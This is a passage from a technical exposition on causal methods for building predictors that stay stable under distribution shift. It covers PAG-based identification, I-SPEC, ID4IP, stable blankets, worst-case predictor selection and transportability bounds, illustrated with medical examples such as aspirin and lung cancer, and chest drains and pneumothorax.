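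E ∘→ X₁ ↔ Y ←∘ X₃, with X₁ → X₂ ← Y.

Both arrows into X₂ are visible. The circle at X₃ leaves open whether asbestos causes cancer or only shares a cause with it, but the prediction is the same either way.

If the graph were fully known, the developer could use the algorithm in Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2006), which returns a formula whenever one exists. Such algorithms remove the mechanism of X₁ from the joint distribution by dividing by a conditional probability of X₁. They cannot do this if a chain of latent confounders links X₁ to one of its effects, because the data then mix the effect of X₁ with the influence of the confounders.

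In a PAG, both the chains of confounders and the effects may be uncertain. *Causal Identification under Markov equivalence* (Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) replaces each notion with a cautious counterpart.

| In a known graph | In a PAG | For aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| A single variable | Its bucket: all variables it reaches through edges with circles at both ends | Aspirin |
| Variables linked to it by latent confounders | Its possible c-component | Aspirin, cancer, asbestos, hospital |
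| Its descendants | Its possible descendants | Aspirin, pain |

Two variables are in the same possible c-component if some path between them has no visible edges and every intermediate variable on that path is a collider. The path from the hospital through aspirin and cancer to asbestos meets this condition. Pain is in a component by itself because both of its edges are visible.

The algorithm can remove a bucket if no variable outside it is both in its possible c-component and among its possible descendants. Aspirin passes, since the only other possible descendant is pain. The formula is then the joint distribution divided by the probability of the bucket given all variables that are not its possible descendants:

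P(e, x₁, x₂, x₃, y) / P(x₁ | e, x₃, y) = P(e, x₃, y) P(x₂ | e, x₁, x₃, y).

The independences in the PAG simplify the right-hand side to P(e) P(x₃, y) P(x₂ | x₁, y). Summing over the hospitals removes P(e), and conditioning on x₂ and x₃ gives

P(y | x₂, x₃, do(x₁)) = P(y | x₃) P(x₂ | x₁, y) / Σ P(y′ | x₃) P(x₂ | x₁, y′),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y′. This is the formula behind the 31% and 23% above, and Subbaswamy and Saria obtain the same one. Of the feature sets, only {X₃} and the empty set are stable, so no method that searches for feature sets alone could find this predictor.

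The test passes here because the hospital column supplies the arrowhead at aspirin on the edge between aspirin and cancer. With records from a single hospital, this edge would be X₁ ∘→ Y, and cancer would be both a possible descendant of aspirin and in its possible c-component. The test would rightly fail, because aspirin might then cause cancer and also share a hidden cause with it. No feature set would be certified either. Medical knowledge that aspirin does not cause lung cancer would restore the arrowhead, and the same formula would follow.

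### Conditional queries

The full CIDP algorithm also has to deal with the variables the predictor conditions on. Jaber and colleagues' version has three phases.

The first handles interventions that split a bucket. Jaber and colleagues illustrate this with the PAG on A, B, C and Y in which every pair except A and Y is adjacent and all edge ends are circles. The whole graph is one bucket, so the algorithm cannot remove the mechanism of A alone. But setting A has the same effect on the distribution of Y given B and C as observing A, so the algorithm can replace do(A) with conditioning on A. The query then becomes the distribution of Y given A, B and C, which can be estimated from observational data.

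The second phase does the reverse, turning a conditioning variable into an intervention wherever the two are equivalent, because some queries become identifiable only in that form. The third phase computes the joint interventional distribution of Y and the remaining conditioning variables by removing one bucket at a time and, where necessary, splitting the result into smaller pieces. It then divides this joint distribution by its sum over the values of Y. In the aspirin example, the first two phases change nothing.

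*Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) gives an earlier test that checks only a bucket's possible children, not its more distant possible descendants. That test passes in more cases, but its formulas are long. Jaber and colleagues prove that the simpler test is enough for the complete procedure.

### When the algorithm returns no formula

When Subbaswamy and Saria published I-SPEC, nobody had proved that CIDP was complete, so a better algorithm might have found a formula where CIDP failed. Jaber and colleagues later proved that their version is complete, so when it fails, the distribution is not identifiable in at least one graph of the class. A developer who gets no formula from this version has to add information, such as another environment or expert knowledge about an edge.

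The theorem assumes that the PAG is correct. It does not establish how many patients are needed to estimate the formula, and Jaber and colleagues warn that simple estimates of long formulas can be poor.

Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, extend identification to data in which a variable's value influences who enters the dataset. Their results also cover some PAGs learned with background knowledge or from a mixture of observational and experimental data. They prove soundness in all these settings, meaning that any formula the algorithm returns is correct, but they prove completeness only for unconditional effects in PAGs without separate context nodes. They also report that some published conditions for non-identifiability, including one by Jaber and coauthors, appear imprecise. A returned formula is therefore more trustworthy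 than a failure to find one, at least for conditional queries on pooled data.

Chen and Mooij stress that identification results also need positivity, which roughly means that every relevant combination of values can occur. If the source hospitals never gave aspirin to patients with lung cancer, the formula would be correct but impossible to estimate, because their records would contain no data on how often lung cancer patients given aspirin have pain.

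They suggest that stopping FCI early could avoid many independence tests, since it may have found enough of the graph to identify a distribution before it finishes.

The larger literature on transportability, which studies how to move causal conclusions between environments, usually starts from more knowledge. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes the standard setting, in which source and target share one known graph and the analyst knows which variables have shifted. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) studies both partial graphs and transportability, but as separate extensions, and its transportability results still require a known graph. It also focuses on choosing actions rather than predicting outcomes.

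Even so, one of their tools shows what remains when a distribution is not identifiable. For any intervention that sets X to x,

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x).

Suppose 30% of patients take aspirin, and 3% of all patients both take it and have cancer. The risk of cancer if everyone took aspirin is then between 3% and 73%. Such a wide range is little help for prediction. Park and Lee can narrow it in some cases by combining experiments from several sources.

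### A linear example with four variables

Subbaswamy and Saria's simulation uses the same graph, with U as the unrecorded common cause of X₁ and Y. Each ε is independent noise, and U, X₃ and all the noise terms have the distribution N(0, 0.01):

- Y = 0.5X₃ + 5U + ε
- X₁ = αU + ε₁
- X₂ = 0.2Y − X₁ + ε₂

The coefficient α differs between environments, as prescription policy does between hospitals. The errors below follow directly from these equations, assuming unlimited training data.

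Given X₃ alone, the variance of Y is 25 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.26. This is the mean squared error of the predictor that uses only X₃, for every α.

**The interventional predictor.** Adding X₁ to X₂ removes the effect of X₁ and leaves 0.2Y + ε₂, which does not depend on α. Combining this with X₃ gives an error of

1 / (1/0.26 + 0.2²/0.01) = 1 / 7.85 ≈ 0.127.

The predictor is about 2.55(X₁ + X₂) + 0.25X₃. It uses all three features in a combination that cancels the unstable part. Almost all of the improvement comes from X₂, since the error would be 0.128 even without X₃.

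An ordinary regression on all features, trained at α = 4, gives roughly 1.52X₁ + 0.45X₂ + 0.46X₃. It uses X₁ as a proxy for U, which works very well as long as α stays near 4.

| Mean squared error | α = −4 | α = 0 | α = 4 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ alone | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Interventional predictor | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| All features, trained at 4 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.022 | 0.18 |
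| All features, trained at 4 and 8 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.048 | 0.022 |

At α = −4, the regression trained at α = 4 has about 36 times its original error. The regression still has a lower error than the interventional predictor when α is between about 1.2 and 7.3, so a developer who expects only small shifts would lose accuracy by choosing the stable predictor.

Subbaswamy and Saria found the same pattern when they trained on pooled data from α = 4 and α = 8, with 50,000 cases from each, and tested at 100 values of α between −5 and 17. Training on two environments makes the ordinary regression less fragile, but it still relies on X₁ as a proxy for U.

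Two regressions produced the interventional predictor. The first regressed X₂ on Y and X₁ to estimate the effect of X₁ on X₂, which is −1. The second regressed Y on X₃ and on X₂ with this estimated effect subtracted. An error in the estimate would leave some of X₁ in the predictor and make it sensitive to α again. That error is tiny with 100,000 cases but might be larger with a few hundred patients.

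### Intensive-care patients at three hospitals

Subbaswamy and Saria also applied I-SPEC to the 24,787 intensive-care patients whose PAG suggested 12 possibly shifted variables. The three hospitals contributed 16,608, 5,621 and 2,558 patients, with in-hospital mortality of 7%, 10% and 12%.

The data had 17 real features, mostly physiological measurements, and one simulated feature, the time of day of laboratory tests, which Subbaswamy and Saria added to create a harmful shift. At the first hospital, 65% of the patients who died had morning tests, compared with 40% of the survivors. At the second, both shares were 50%. At the third, 40% of the patients who died had morning tests, compared with 65% of the survivors.

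They compared three logistic regressions. One used all the features, one was stable to shifts in all 12 variables, and one was stable to shifts only in admission type and test time. They trained each on 80% of the first hospital's patients and tested it on held-out patients from every hospital, repeating this with 100 random splits. They also trained models at the other hospitals and used rank correlation to measure how similarly two models from different hospitals ordered the same patients by risk, with 1 meaning the same order.

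| Model | Features used | Median AUROC, first hospital | Second | Third | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Stable to all 12 shifts | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Stable to two shifts | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The model stable to two shifts did slightly better than the one with all features at both new hospitals, and its rankings depended less on where it was trained. The rankings from the all-features models varied widely, with correlations as low as 0.34. The model stable to every detected shift had the most consistent rankings, but it had a lower AUROC than the all-features model even at the third hospital, where the simulated relation had reversed.

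These results are encouraging but limited as evidence for I-SPEC:

- The main shift was simulated. Without it, the drop from 0.88 to 0.80 might have been much smaller.
- Subbaswamy and Saria chose the two mutable variables by judgement. Another team might have included bicarbonate, for example, and obtained a less accurate model.
- They learned the PAG from all three hospitals, including the two they tested on. The study therefore does not show how well the method chooses features for a hospital it has never seen.
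- Neither stable model uses admission type or test time, so both amount to ordinary predictors on a subset of features. Only the simulation shows a gain from an interventional distribution that no feature set provides.

The PAG also contains at least one error. Subbaswamy and Saria generated the test time from mortality, so the true graph has an arrow from death to test time. The PAG has a bidirected edge there, which rules this arrow out. Both stable models leave out test time, but the same statistical tests determined the other edges next to the outcome.

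Selection may also bias the results, because the study included only patients who stayed in intensive care for more than 24 hours, which excludes anyone who died there on the first day. FCI, as used in the study, assumes no selection effects. Chen and Mooij's method allows for them, but its formulas describe the selected patients rather than everyone admitted.

### The cost of the search

With 18 features, I-SPEC's exhaustive search covers 262,144 subsets, and each may require running CIDP and fitting a model. Subbaswamy and Saria note that finding the best set is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always succeeds. They suggest a greedy search or discarding weak features first. Either approach can miss the best predictor, but every candidate still has to pass one of the stability tests.

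The search is even larger if the developer may also intervene on variables other than the mutable ones, which sometimes makes a distribution identifiable. *Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure* (Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu, 2023) analyses such a search for the graph surgery estimator, an earlier method for known graphs by Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria. The paper's bound on the search's running time quadruples with each added variable.

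Lee and colleagues' algorithm, ID4IP, avoids this search when the full graph is known. It first finds the largest set of variables that contains Y and meets two conditions. Every member must be an ancestor of Y through directed paths inside the set, and latent confounders inside the set must link every member to Y. If any member is mutable, no stable predictor of this kind exists and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it can intervene on the parents of the set and condition on its members, and the resulting distribution is stable and identifiable.

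To find more informative predictors, the algorithm then adds effects of Y and variables that share a latent confounder with Y, provided that the sets it builds for them contain no mutable variable. It greedily chooses which features to condition on.

In the aspirin example, the first set contains only cancer (Y), whose parent is asbestos exposure (X₃). This gives P(Y | do(X₃)), which equals P(Y | X₃). Next, the algorithm adds pain (X₂), which has no latent confounders. The set's parents are now aspirin (X₁) and asbestos, so the new predictor is P(Y | X₂, do(X₁, X₃)). I-SPEC finds the same interventional predictor by trying subsets.

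The stopping rule also covers the case where an unrecorded lung condition makes people prone to both chest injury and pneumothorax. If injury also causes pneumothorax and is mutable, injury belongs to the first set. Then neither conditioning nor intervening gives a stable predictor, even when the full graph is known.

ID4IP runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph, not counting the identification algorithm it calls. Given the correct graph, it finds at least one stable predictor whenever one exists, though not necessarily the most accurate one. Lee and colleagues compared it with the exhaustive search under time limits. On one random graph with 32 recorded variables, the exhaustive search found no predictor in the first 100 seconds.

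Both methods also ran for two minutes on adapted versions of two published datasets. On an 11-variable protein dataset, both reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.80, compared with 0.53 for a logistic regression. On data from a 37-variable model of patient monitoring, ID4IP scored 0.83. The exhaustive search scored 0.57, only slightly better than the logistic regression's 0.52, because it ran out of time.

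A developer with only a PAG cannot run ID4IP as it stands. The algorithm requires exact information about which variables are ancestors of the outcome and which share latent confounders with it, and a PAG may leave both undetermined. Running the algorithm on one graph picked from the equivalence class would be fast, but its guarantee would hold only for that graph.

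## Choosing among the stable predictors

I-SPEC chooses the predictor with the lowest error on source data among those that pass its tests. The ranking can differ on target data, because a stable distribution fixes the relation between features and outcome but not the size of the error.

Suppose that 20% of patients at every hospital have pneumothorax, that only the use of chest drains is mutable, and that a drain relieves breathlessness. Among patients without a drain, 80% of those with pneumothorax are breathless, compared with 30% of the others. Among patients with a drain, 30% are breathless whether or not they have pneumothorax.

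Two predictors are then stable. One assigns every patient the base rate of 20%. The other is the interventional predictor, P(pneumothorax | breathlessness, do(drain)), which assigns 40% to a breathless patient without a drain, 7% to a patient with neither, and 20% to anyone with a drain.

| Who has a visible drain | Mean squared error, base rate | Mean squared error, interventional predictor |
|---|---|---|
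| 10% of patients with pneumothorax, 2% of the others | 0.160 | 0.137 |
| 80% of patients with pneumothorax, 2% of the others | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| All patients with pneumothorax, none of the others | 0.160 | 0.169 |

A developer with data from the first kind of hospital would choose the interventional predictor, which has the higher worst-case error. At the third kind of hospital, this predictor estimates a 20% risk for every patient with pneumothorax and a 40% risk for some healthy patients.

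This reversal cannot happen between two certified feature sets if one contains the other. The predictor using the larger set is the true average of the outcome given those features in every environment, so the extra features cannot raise its squared error in any of them. The interventional predictor instead gives correct risks for a population in which, unlike in real hospitals, doctors give patients drains regardless of disease.

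*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives an example with a larger gap. The interventional predictor has an error of 1/4 in the source, compared with 2/3 for a predictor without features. In the worst environment, its error rises to 3/4, while the error of the predictor without features stays at 2/3.

### The stable blanket

If the developer considers only feature sets and there are no latent confounders, one choice is best in every environment. Call a feature forbidden if it is a mutable direct effect of the outcome Y or a descendant of one. The stable blanket, which Pfister and colleagues introduced in 2021, consists of:

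- the direct causes of Y,
- the direct effects of Y that are not forbidden,
- the other direct causes of those effects.

If the drain does not affect breathlessness, the stable blanket of pneumothorax is injury and breathlessness. If the drain relieves breathlessness, only injury remains.

Kühne and colleagues prove that the blanket's predictor has the lowest error in every environment among all predictors that use no forbidden features. The blanket is a separating set, and all other permitted features are independent of Y given the blanket, so adding them would not reduce the error. The proof assumes that the mechanism of Y does not change.

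A developer who doesn't know the causal graph can use Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' rule, which selects the most predictive feature set that passes the invariance test. Under faithfulness and with unlimited data, this set predicts as well as the stable blanket if every set invariant across the sources is also invariant in the target. If the target has a shift that the sources lack, the rule can select a forbidden feature, as it did with the drain when the sources differed only in season.

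Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also proved that the predictor for an invariant set is optimal in the worst case over all distributions that share the same conditional distribution of Y given that set. Kühne and colleagues point out that this family of distributions depends on the set, so we cannot use the result to decide which of two invariant sets is safer.

With latent confounders, the graph alone may not determine which stable set of variables predicts Y best. In one example, the environment affects X₂, which affects X₃, and Y affects X₁. One latent variable links X₁ and X₂, and another links X₃ and Y. Conditioning on either {X₁} or {X₂, X₃} separates Y from the environment, but conditioning on all three variables does not. Which of the two sets predicts better depends on how strongly Y affects X₁.

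| Mean squared error | a = 2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| {X₁} | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| {X₂, X₃} | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both, combined through X₁ and X₃ − X₂ | 0.19 | 0.63 |

These errors are the same in every environment, so source data are enough to choose among the sets. The combination in the last row is the interventional predictor that sets X₂. Unlike in the drain example, it has a lower error here than every separating set.

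### Shifts that respond to the predictor

Kühne and colleagues study shifts that occur because people react to a prediction. In their game, a leader publishes a predictor, and a follower then changes some features to suit their own aims.

Credit scoring is one of their examples. Some companies charge applicants to become authorised users of a stranger's well-managed credit card account. The account improves the applicant's credit record, but not their chance of repaying a loan. They cite an estimate that adding such an account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher category. In 2007, the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore these accounts. After warnings that ignoring them might break lending rules, FICO gave them less weight instead.

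A cautious leader might use only the direct causes of the outcome, so that followers can't change the prediction by manipulating the outcome's effects. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is at least as good as the direct causes against two kinds of follower. The first tries to maximise the leader's error, and the second wants a high or low prediction but incurs a penalty for changing features. Both predictors have the same average in every environment, so the second kind of follower makes the same choice under either, and the blanket then has the lower error. The direct causes can do better when followers have other aims, as in one example where the leader's error is 0.22 with the direct causes and 0.25 with the blanket.

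Their linear simulation shows how much using the blanket can reduce error. The outcome has two direct causes and two effects, one stable and one mutable. The simulation's equations give an error of 0.16 with the causes alone and 0.083 with the blanket, whatever the follower does. A predictor that uses all features has an error of 0.016 before the follower acts, but this rises to about 0.35 if the follower adds one unit to the mutable effect.

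For leaders without a graph, they propose stabilized classification, an adaptation of Pfister and colleagues' stabilized regression:

1. Test each feature set for invariance across the training environments, and discard those that fail.
2. Discard sets that predict clearly worse than the best remaining one, with a cutoff from resampled data.
3. Average the predictions of the sets that are left.

Averaging makes the result less dependent on a single wrong test than choosing one set would.

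The experiment used a light tunnel, a physical device with a coloured light source and three pairs of sensors. The leader predicted a binary outcome derived from a sensor in the first pair. The follower could interfere with the third pair, using up to 49 settings. Stabilized classification, trained on three environments, selected the light's colour settings and the second pair of sensors as features. Once the follower could choose among about five or more settings, stabilized classification tied for the lowest error with a predictor that used these features from the start.

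The device's published partial graph would have led to a worse choice. If the graph is treated as complete, the stable blanket contains only the colour settings, and the predictor based on them had a higher error. Tests rejected some independences that the graph implies, so Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden influence such as background light. Though limited to one device, this result shows that a slightly wrong graph can be less useful than invariance tests when the training data contain the relevant shift.

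### When all the stable information is safest

In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu and colleagues study how to choose among interventional predictors. Each candidate sets all the mutable variables and conditions on some subset of the stable ones. They aim to minimise the largest mean squared error over all environments, a minimax criterion.

The method assumes that there are no latent confounders, that the mechanism of Y does not change, and that every mutable mechanism differed between at least two training environments. If a mechanism changes for the first time in the target, the method will already have classified its variable as stable.

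Under these assumptions, conditioning on all the stable variables is minimax optimal if no stable direct effect of Y is also a descendant of a mutable direct effect of Y. For example, suppose Y is pneumothorax, which causes both breathlessness (stable) and the use of a drain (mutable). The condition holds if the drain does not affect breathlessness, but fails if the drain relieves it.

When the condition holds, the interventional predictor reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution given the features that are not forbidden, so it makes the same predictions as the stable blanket. Kühne and colleagues reach the same graphical condition from the other direction and prove that, when it holds, the blanket is worst-case optimal among all predictors, provided that every environment has a matching one in which the mutable direct effects become pure noise. In such an environment the forbidden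 features add no information, so no predictor can beat the blanket. If only mild shifts are possible, the guarantee may not apply, and a predictor that uses the drain may be better even in the worst case.

When the condition fails, using less of the stable information can be safer. Liu and colleagues show this for three binary variables with the same graph as pneumothorax, drain and breathlessness. It also happens in the example at the start of this section, where ignoring breathlessness gives a worst-case error of 0.160 and using it gives 0.169.

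But the same graph allows the opposite. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, half the cases have the outcome. The stable effect always matches the outcome when the mutable variable is 0, and is wrong with probability p when the mutable variable is 1. If p is 10%, a predictor that uses both variables has an error of at most 0.09 in every environment, while the stable blanket, which is empty, has an error of 0.25. The choice therefore depends on the probabilities as well as the graph.

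### Testing the condition with part of the graph

A developer doesn't need the whole graph to check the condition. Liu and colleagues' test uses pooled data with an environment column E.

1. **Find the adjacencies and the mutable variables.** This works like the first step of FCI, and the mutable variables are those that keep an edge to E.
2. **Find the mutable direct effects of Y.** For each mutable variable next to Y, take the set that separates Y from E and add the variable to it. If Y and E become dependent, the variable is a collider between them, so its edge with Y points away from Y.
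3. **Find their descendants.** Work outwards from these effects. If a stable variable B is next to the drain, test whether the drain is a collider between E and B. If it is not, the drain affects B. For a mutable neighbour that is not adjacent to Y, run the test with Y in place of E.
4. **Check for an edge between Y and any of these descendants,** leaving out the mutable direct effects themselves. An edge means that the condition fails. Its direction is already clear, since all of these variables are descendants of Y and the graph has no cycles.

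Edges among the causes of Y can stay undirected. In the drain example, the developer would find from the test that breathlessness is a descendant of the drain and adjacent to pneumothorax, and so would have to compare worst-case errors.

That comparison requires knowing more of the graph, including the direct causes of each mutable variable and of each of its descendants. Liu and colleagues orient an edge between two mutable variables using CD-NOD's check for independently changing mechanisms.

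### Computing the worst case

A predictor's worst-case error is its largest error over all the ways the mutable mechanisms could change. Liu and colleagues prove that it is enough to consider deterministic rules, which assign one value to a mutable variable for each combination of its causes. A random rule's error is an average over the values it might assign, so it can't exceed the error from always assigning the worst value.

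The drain example has only four such rules. The interventional predictor's error is 0.133 if nobody gets a drain, 0.160 if everybody does, 0.124 if only patients without pneumothorax do, and 0.169 if only patients with pneumothorax do.

With continuous variables, the method trains a neural network to act as the harmful rule. The network sets the mutable variables, estimated equations regenerate everything downstream, and training maximizes the predictor's error. The developer repeats this for each subset of stable variables and keeps the subset with the smallest maximum error. If training fails to find the worst rule, the method will underestimate the predictor's worst-case error.

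The minimax criterion is also debatable, because its maximum covers every rule, including one that puts drains only into healthy patients. In the drain example, the minimax choice is 0.009 better in the worst case but 0.023 worse at the first kind of hospital. A developer who could rule out hospitals of the second and third kinds would do better with the interventional predictor.

Many subsets give the same predictor, so a search can cover fewer of them. Suppose Y starts a chain of 20 stable variables, Y → A₁ → A₂ → … → A₂₀. Only the selected variable nearest to Y affects the prediction, so the chain's million or so subsets fall into 21 classes. In general, Liu and colleagues call two subsets equivalent if they share a part that separates the rest of both from Y.

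The algorithm finds these classes recursively. It goes through every way to include or exclude the neighbours of Y, and for each one builds a MAG over the remaining variables, treating the excluded neighbours as latent. It then repeats this on that graph. Any graph that is Markov equivalent to the true one gives the same classes, so this step does not require knowing more edge directions.

The number of classes is polynomial in the number of stable variables if most variables have at most two neighbours and form only a few chains, and the number of variables with more than two neighbours grows no faster than the logarithm of the total. In a densely connected graph, the search can take exponential time.

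### Results on synthetic data and Alzheimer's disease

Liu and colleagues generated 20 environments with 100 cases each, trained on ten of them and tested on the rest, and repeated this five times. The graphical condition held in one version of the experiment and failed in the other.

They also used brain scans, demographic data and genetic data to predict a questionnaire score that measures how well people manage everyday activities. The 757 cases came from seven age groups. They trained on four groups and tested on the other three, with three random splits.

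| Largest mean squared error in a test environment | Synthetic, condition holds | Synthetic, condition fails | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 1.336 | 1.861 | 1.399 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.855 | 2.331 | 1.176 |
| Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' method | 1.211 | 1.254 | 1.165 |
| Graph surgery estimator | 0.926 | 1.101 | 1.069 |
| IB-IRM | 1.076 | 1.079 | 1.222 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 0.926 | 1.079 | 0.890 |

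The graph surgery estimator uses the same interventional predictors but selects among them by validation error. IB-IRM learns a representation of the features instead of selecting a subset. On each version of the synthetic data, the new method tied with one of these two.

It had a clear advantage only on the Alzheimer's data. There the condition failed because the learned graph had an arrow from the score to the medial temporal lobe, which was also a descendant of a mutable direct effect. The search covered 25,307 classes and took 42 hours. Liu and colleagues estimate that searching all of the more than 33 million subsets would have taken 6.4 years.

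In this test, subsets with lower validation error tended to have higher worst-case error. The same happened in the synthetic version where the condition failed.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the Alzheimer's result. The smallest age group had only 27 cases and the study used only three splits, so a few patients could change the maximum a lot. The assumption of no latent confounders is also doubtful. A questionnaire score can't shrink a brain region, so the arrow from the score to the region makes sense only if the score stands in for the disease. If the score measures the disease imperfectly, the disease is an unmeasured common cause of the score and the brain changes.

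### Bounding the loss when no predictor passes

If injury causes pneumothorax, an unrecorded lung condition contributes to both, and injury is mutable, neither conditioning nor intervening gives a stable predictor. The developer can still calculate how large a given predictor's error could become. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to do this from the source data and a causal diagram, which may include latent confounders. The developer also states, for each source, which mechanisms may differ in the target. The method then finds the predictor's largest loss in any target that fits the data, the diagram and these statements.

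For discrete variables, they describe each possible model by how individuals would respond. In the injury example, there are four kinds of patient: those who would have pneumothorax whether or not they were injured, those who never would, those who would only if injured, and those who would only if uninjured. The lung condition may make some kinds more likely to be injured. In the target, the share of each kind stays the same, but which patients are injured may change.

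A classifier that predicts that nobody has pneumothorax is wrong for 20% of patients at the first hospital of the running example. But the same records also fit a model in which every patient without pneumothorax would have had it with the opposite injury status. Everybody in a target population could then have pneumothorax, so the bound on the classifier's error is 100%. If doctors know that an injury never prevents pneumothorax, the 20% of patients who were injured but did not have it would not have had it uninjured either. The bound then falls to 80%, which is still too weak to be useful.

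A second source can help much more. Jalaldoust and colleagues consider a feature and an outcome with the same kind of graph. One source shares the outcome's mechanism with the target and the other shares the feature's mechanism. A classifier with errors of about 11% and 6% in the two sources has a worst-case error of 18% in the target.

For larger problems, the Neural-TR algorithm represents each mechanism with a neural network and uses the same network for two environments when they share a mechanism. If a source already determines part of the target's distribution, the algorithm fits that part directly. It then varies the remaining parts to find the predictor's largest possible loss.

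Choosing by a bound can also lead to a predictor that every stability test would reject. In one of their simulations, a classifier that uses the ten direct causes of the outcome has an error of 20% in every environment. Another classifier uses only an effect Z, which equals the outcome in 90% of cases and otherwise equals a mutable variable W. Z is not a separating set, because conditioning on it opens a path through W. But the second classifier's error can never exceed 10%, so it is the better choice even in the worst case.

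The same simulation shows that the gradient search can underestimate the worst-case error. Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of about 5% for Z, but the equations allow 10% if W always differs from the outcome. They report 90% for a classifier that uses W directly, although a target that reverses W would make it wrong every time. The theorem guarantees the bound for the true maximum, which a gradient search may not reach.

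Their second algorithm, Causal Robust Optimization, uses such bounds to train a classifier. It finds the worst target for the current classifier, adds simulated data from that target to a collection, and retrains to minimise the largest error across the collection. It stops when a new target no longer raises that error noticeably.

One test of Causal Robust Optimization used images of coloured digits, where colour matched the label in 90% of cases in one source and 80% in the other. An ordinary classifier relied on colour and had a worst-case error of about 95%. Causal Robust Optimization first encountered a target in which green went with the label, then one in which red did, and finally learned to ignore colour. Its worst-case error was about 25%, the same as for a classifier trained on grey images. It had the advantage of a diagram that identified colour as the mutable variable.

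### A bound over an equivalence class

Jalaldoust and colleagues assume the causal diagram is known. A developer who knows only an equivalence class could calculate the bound for each graph in the class and use the largest. That bound would be valid as long as the class contains the true graph, even if no predictor is certified.

The drawback is a weaker bound. Suppose X and Y are binary, each value of X is equally common, and Y equals X 90% of the time for either value of X. There are no latent confounders, X is mutable, and the data come from one environment, so X → Y and Y → X are both possible.

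| Classifier | Worst error if X → Y | Worst error if Y → X | Bound for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict that Y equals X | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Always predict that Y is 1 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No classifier has a better guarantee over the class than a coin flip, because under Y → X a target could reverse any association between X and Y that the classifier relied on. The calculation gives the developer a valid guarantee where certification gives none, but it also shows that X cannot improve that guarantee without more information about the edge.

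Computing the bound can also take a long time, because each graph needs its own optimisation and a class can contain a great many graphs, especially if it allows latent confounders. The developer can skip a graph if another has the same edges plus extra latent confounders, because the larger graph allows every model that the smaller one does. They can also stop and reject the predictor as soon as one graph gives an unacceptable bound. But to accept a predictor, they have to cover every remaining graph, and stopping the optimisation too early on any of them could make the final bound too low.

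In the example, evidence that Y does not cause X would leave only the first graph and reduce the bound for predicting that Y equals X from 100% to 10%.

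## Using a few labelled target cases to settle what the graph leaves open

A few labelled target cases can sometimes replace evidence about an edge. With the two linear models that fitted the same source data, using the value of X as the prediction for Y was safe after the shift only under X → Y, and always predicting zero was safe only under Y → X. If a developer learns the outcomes of five target cases and keeps the predictor with the lower total error on them, they will pick the better one 96% of the time under X → Y and 99% under Y → X.

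Kostin and colleagues work out when this approach succeeds. In their setting, supervised domain adaptation, the developer has plenty of source data and a small number n of target cases with known outcomes. They judge a predictor by its target risk, meaning its mean squared error in this one target, regardless of how it would perform under other shifts.

### Candidates instead of certified sets

Without target labels, a developer cannot tell whether the true graph is one in which their feature set is unstable, so certification requires stability in every graph of the class. With target labels, the developer can try several sets and reject those that fail. An extra candidate then requires only enough labels to reject it, so it makes sense to keep any set that is stable in at least one graph.

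Kostin and colleagues build such a list, which they call the sufficient invariance collection. Let the shift set S be the variables whose mechanisms differ between source and target, and assume that it excludes the outcome Y. For a known graph G and a known S, the collection consists of the maximal feature sets that separate Y from the shift, meaning those that are not contained in any larger separating set. If several graphs or shift sets are possible, the developer pools the collections for every possible combination of graph and shift set.

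Maximal sets are enough because the larger of two nested stable sets is at least as accurate as the smaller. Under faithfulness, the collection therefore contains a set at least as accurate in the target as any other stable set.

Their running example has four features and no latent confounders. X₁ and X₂ cause Y, which causes X₃ and X₄. The target differs from the source in the mechanisms of X₁, X₂ and X₃.

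| Known about the graph | Known about the shift | Candidate sets |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 1: {X₁, X₂, X₄} |
| Everything | Nothing | 4: {X₁, X₂}, with or without X₃ and X₄ |
| X₁ causes Y | Everything | 7: every set with X₁ except {X₁, X₂, X₃} |
| X₁ causes Y | Nothing | 8: every set with X₁ |
| Nothing | Nothing | All 16 |

A developer who knows the shift but little of the graph can rule out only the set {X₁, X₂, X₃}. The mechanism of X₄ has not shifted, so X₄ is harmful only if it is a descendant of a shifted effect of Y. That effect would have to be X₂ or X₃, and the developer would have to drop it along with X₄.

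Without latent confounders, full causal knowledge always leaves a single set, which predicts as well as the stable blanket. Latent confounders can raise the number to as many as 2^(d/4) sets for d features, or 1,024 for 40 features. A developer who has a PAG can use it to check whether a given set is stable in any of its graphs, without listing them.

### Sets that pass on the sources

A developer with several source environments can also list candidates without a graph, by keeping every feature set that passes an invariance test on the sources. Kostin and colleagues call these sets the source-invariance collection. If Y's mechanism is the same in every environment and no latent confounders affect Y, the collection includes the set of Y's direct causes, so at least one candidate is stable in the target. However, the collection can also include unstable sets and can miss the most accurate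 stable one.

The equations of the four-feature example show the difference:

- Y = X₁ + X₂ + U
- X₃ = Y + U₃
- X₄ = Y + U₄

In the source, X₁, X₂ and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The target adds a constant t to X₁, X₂ and the equation for X₃.
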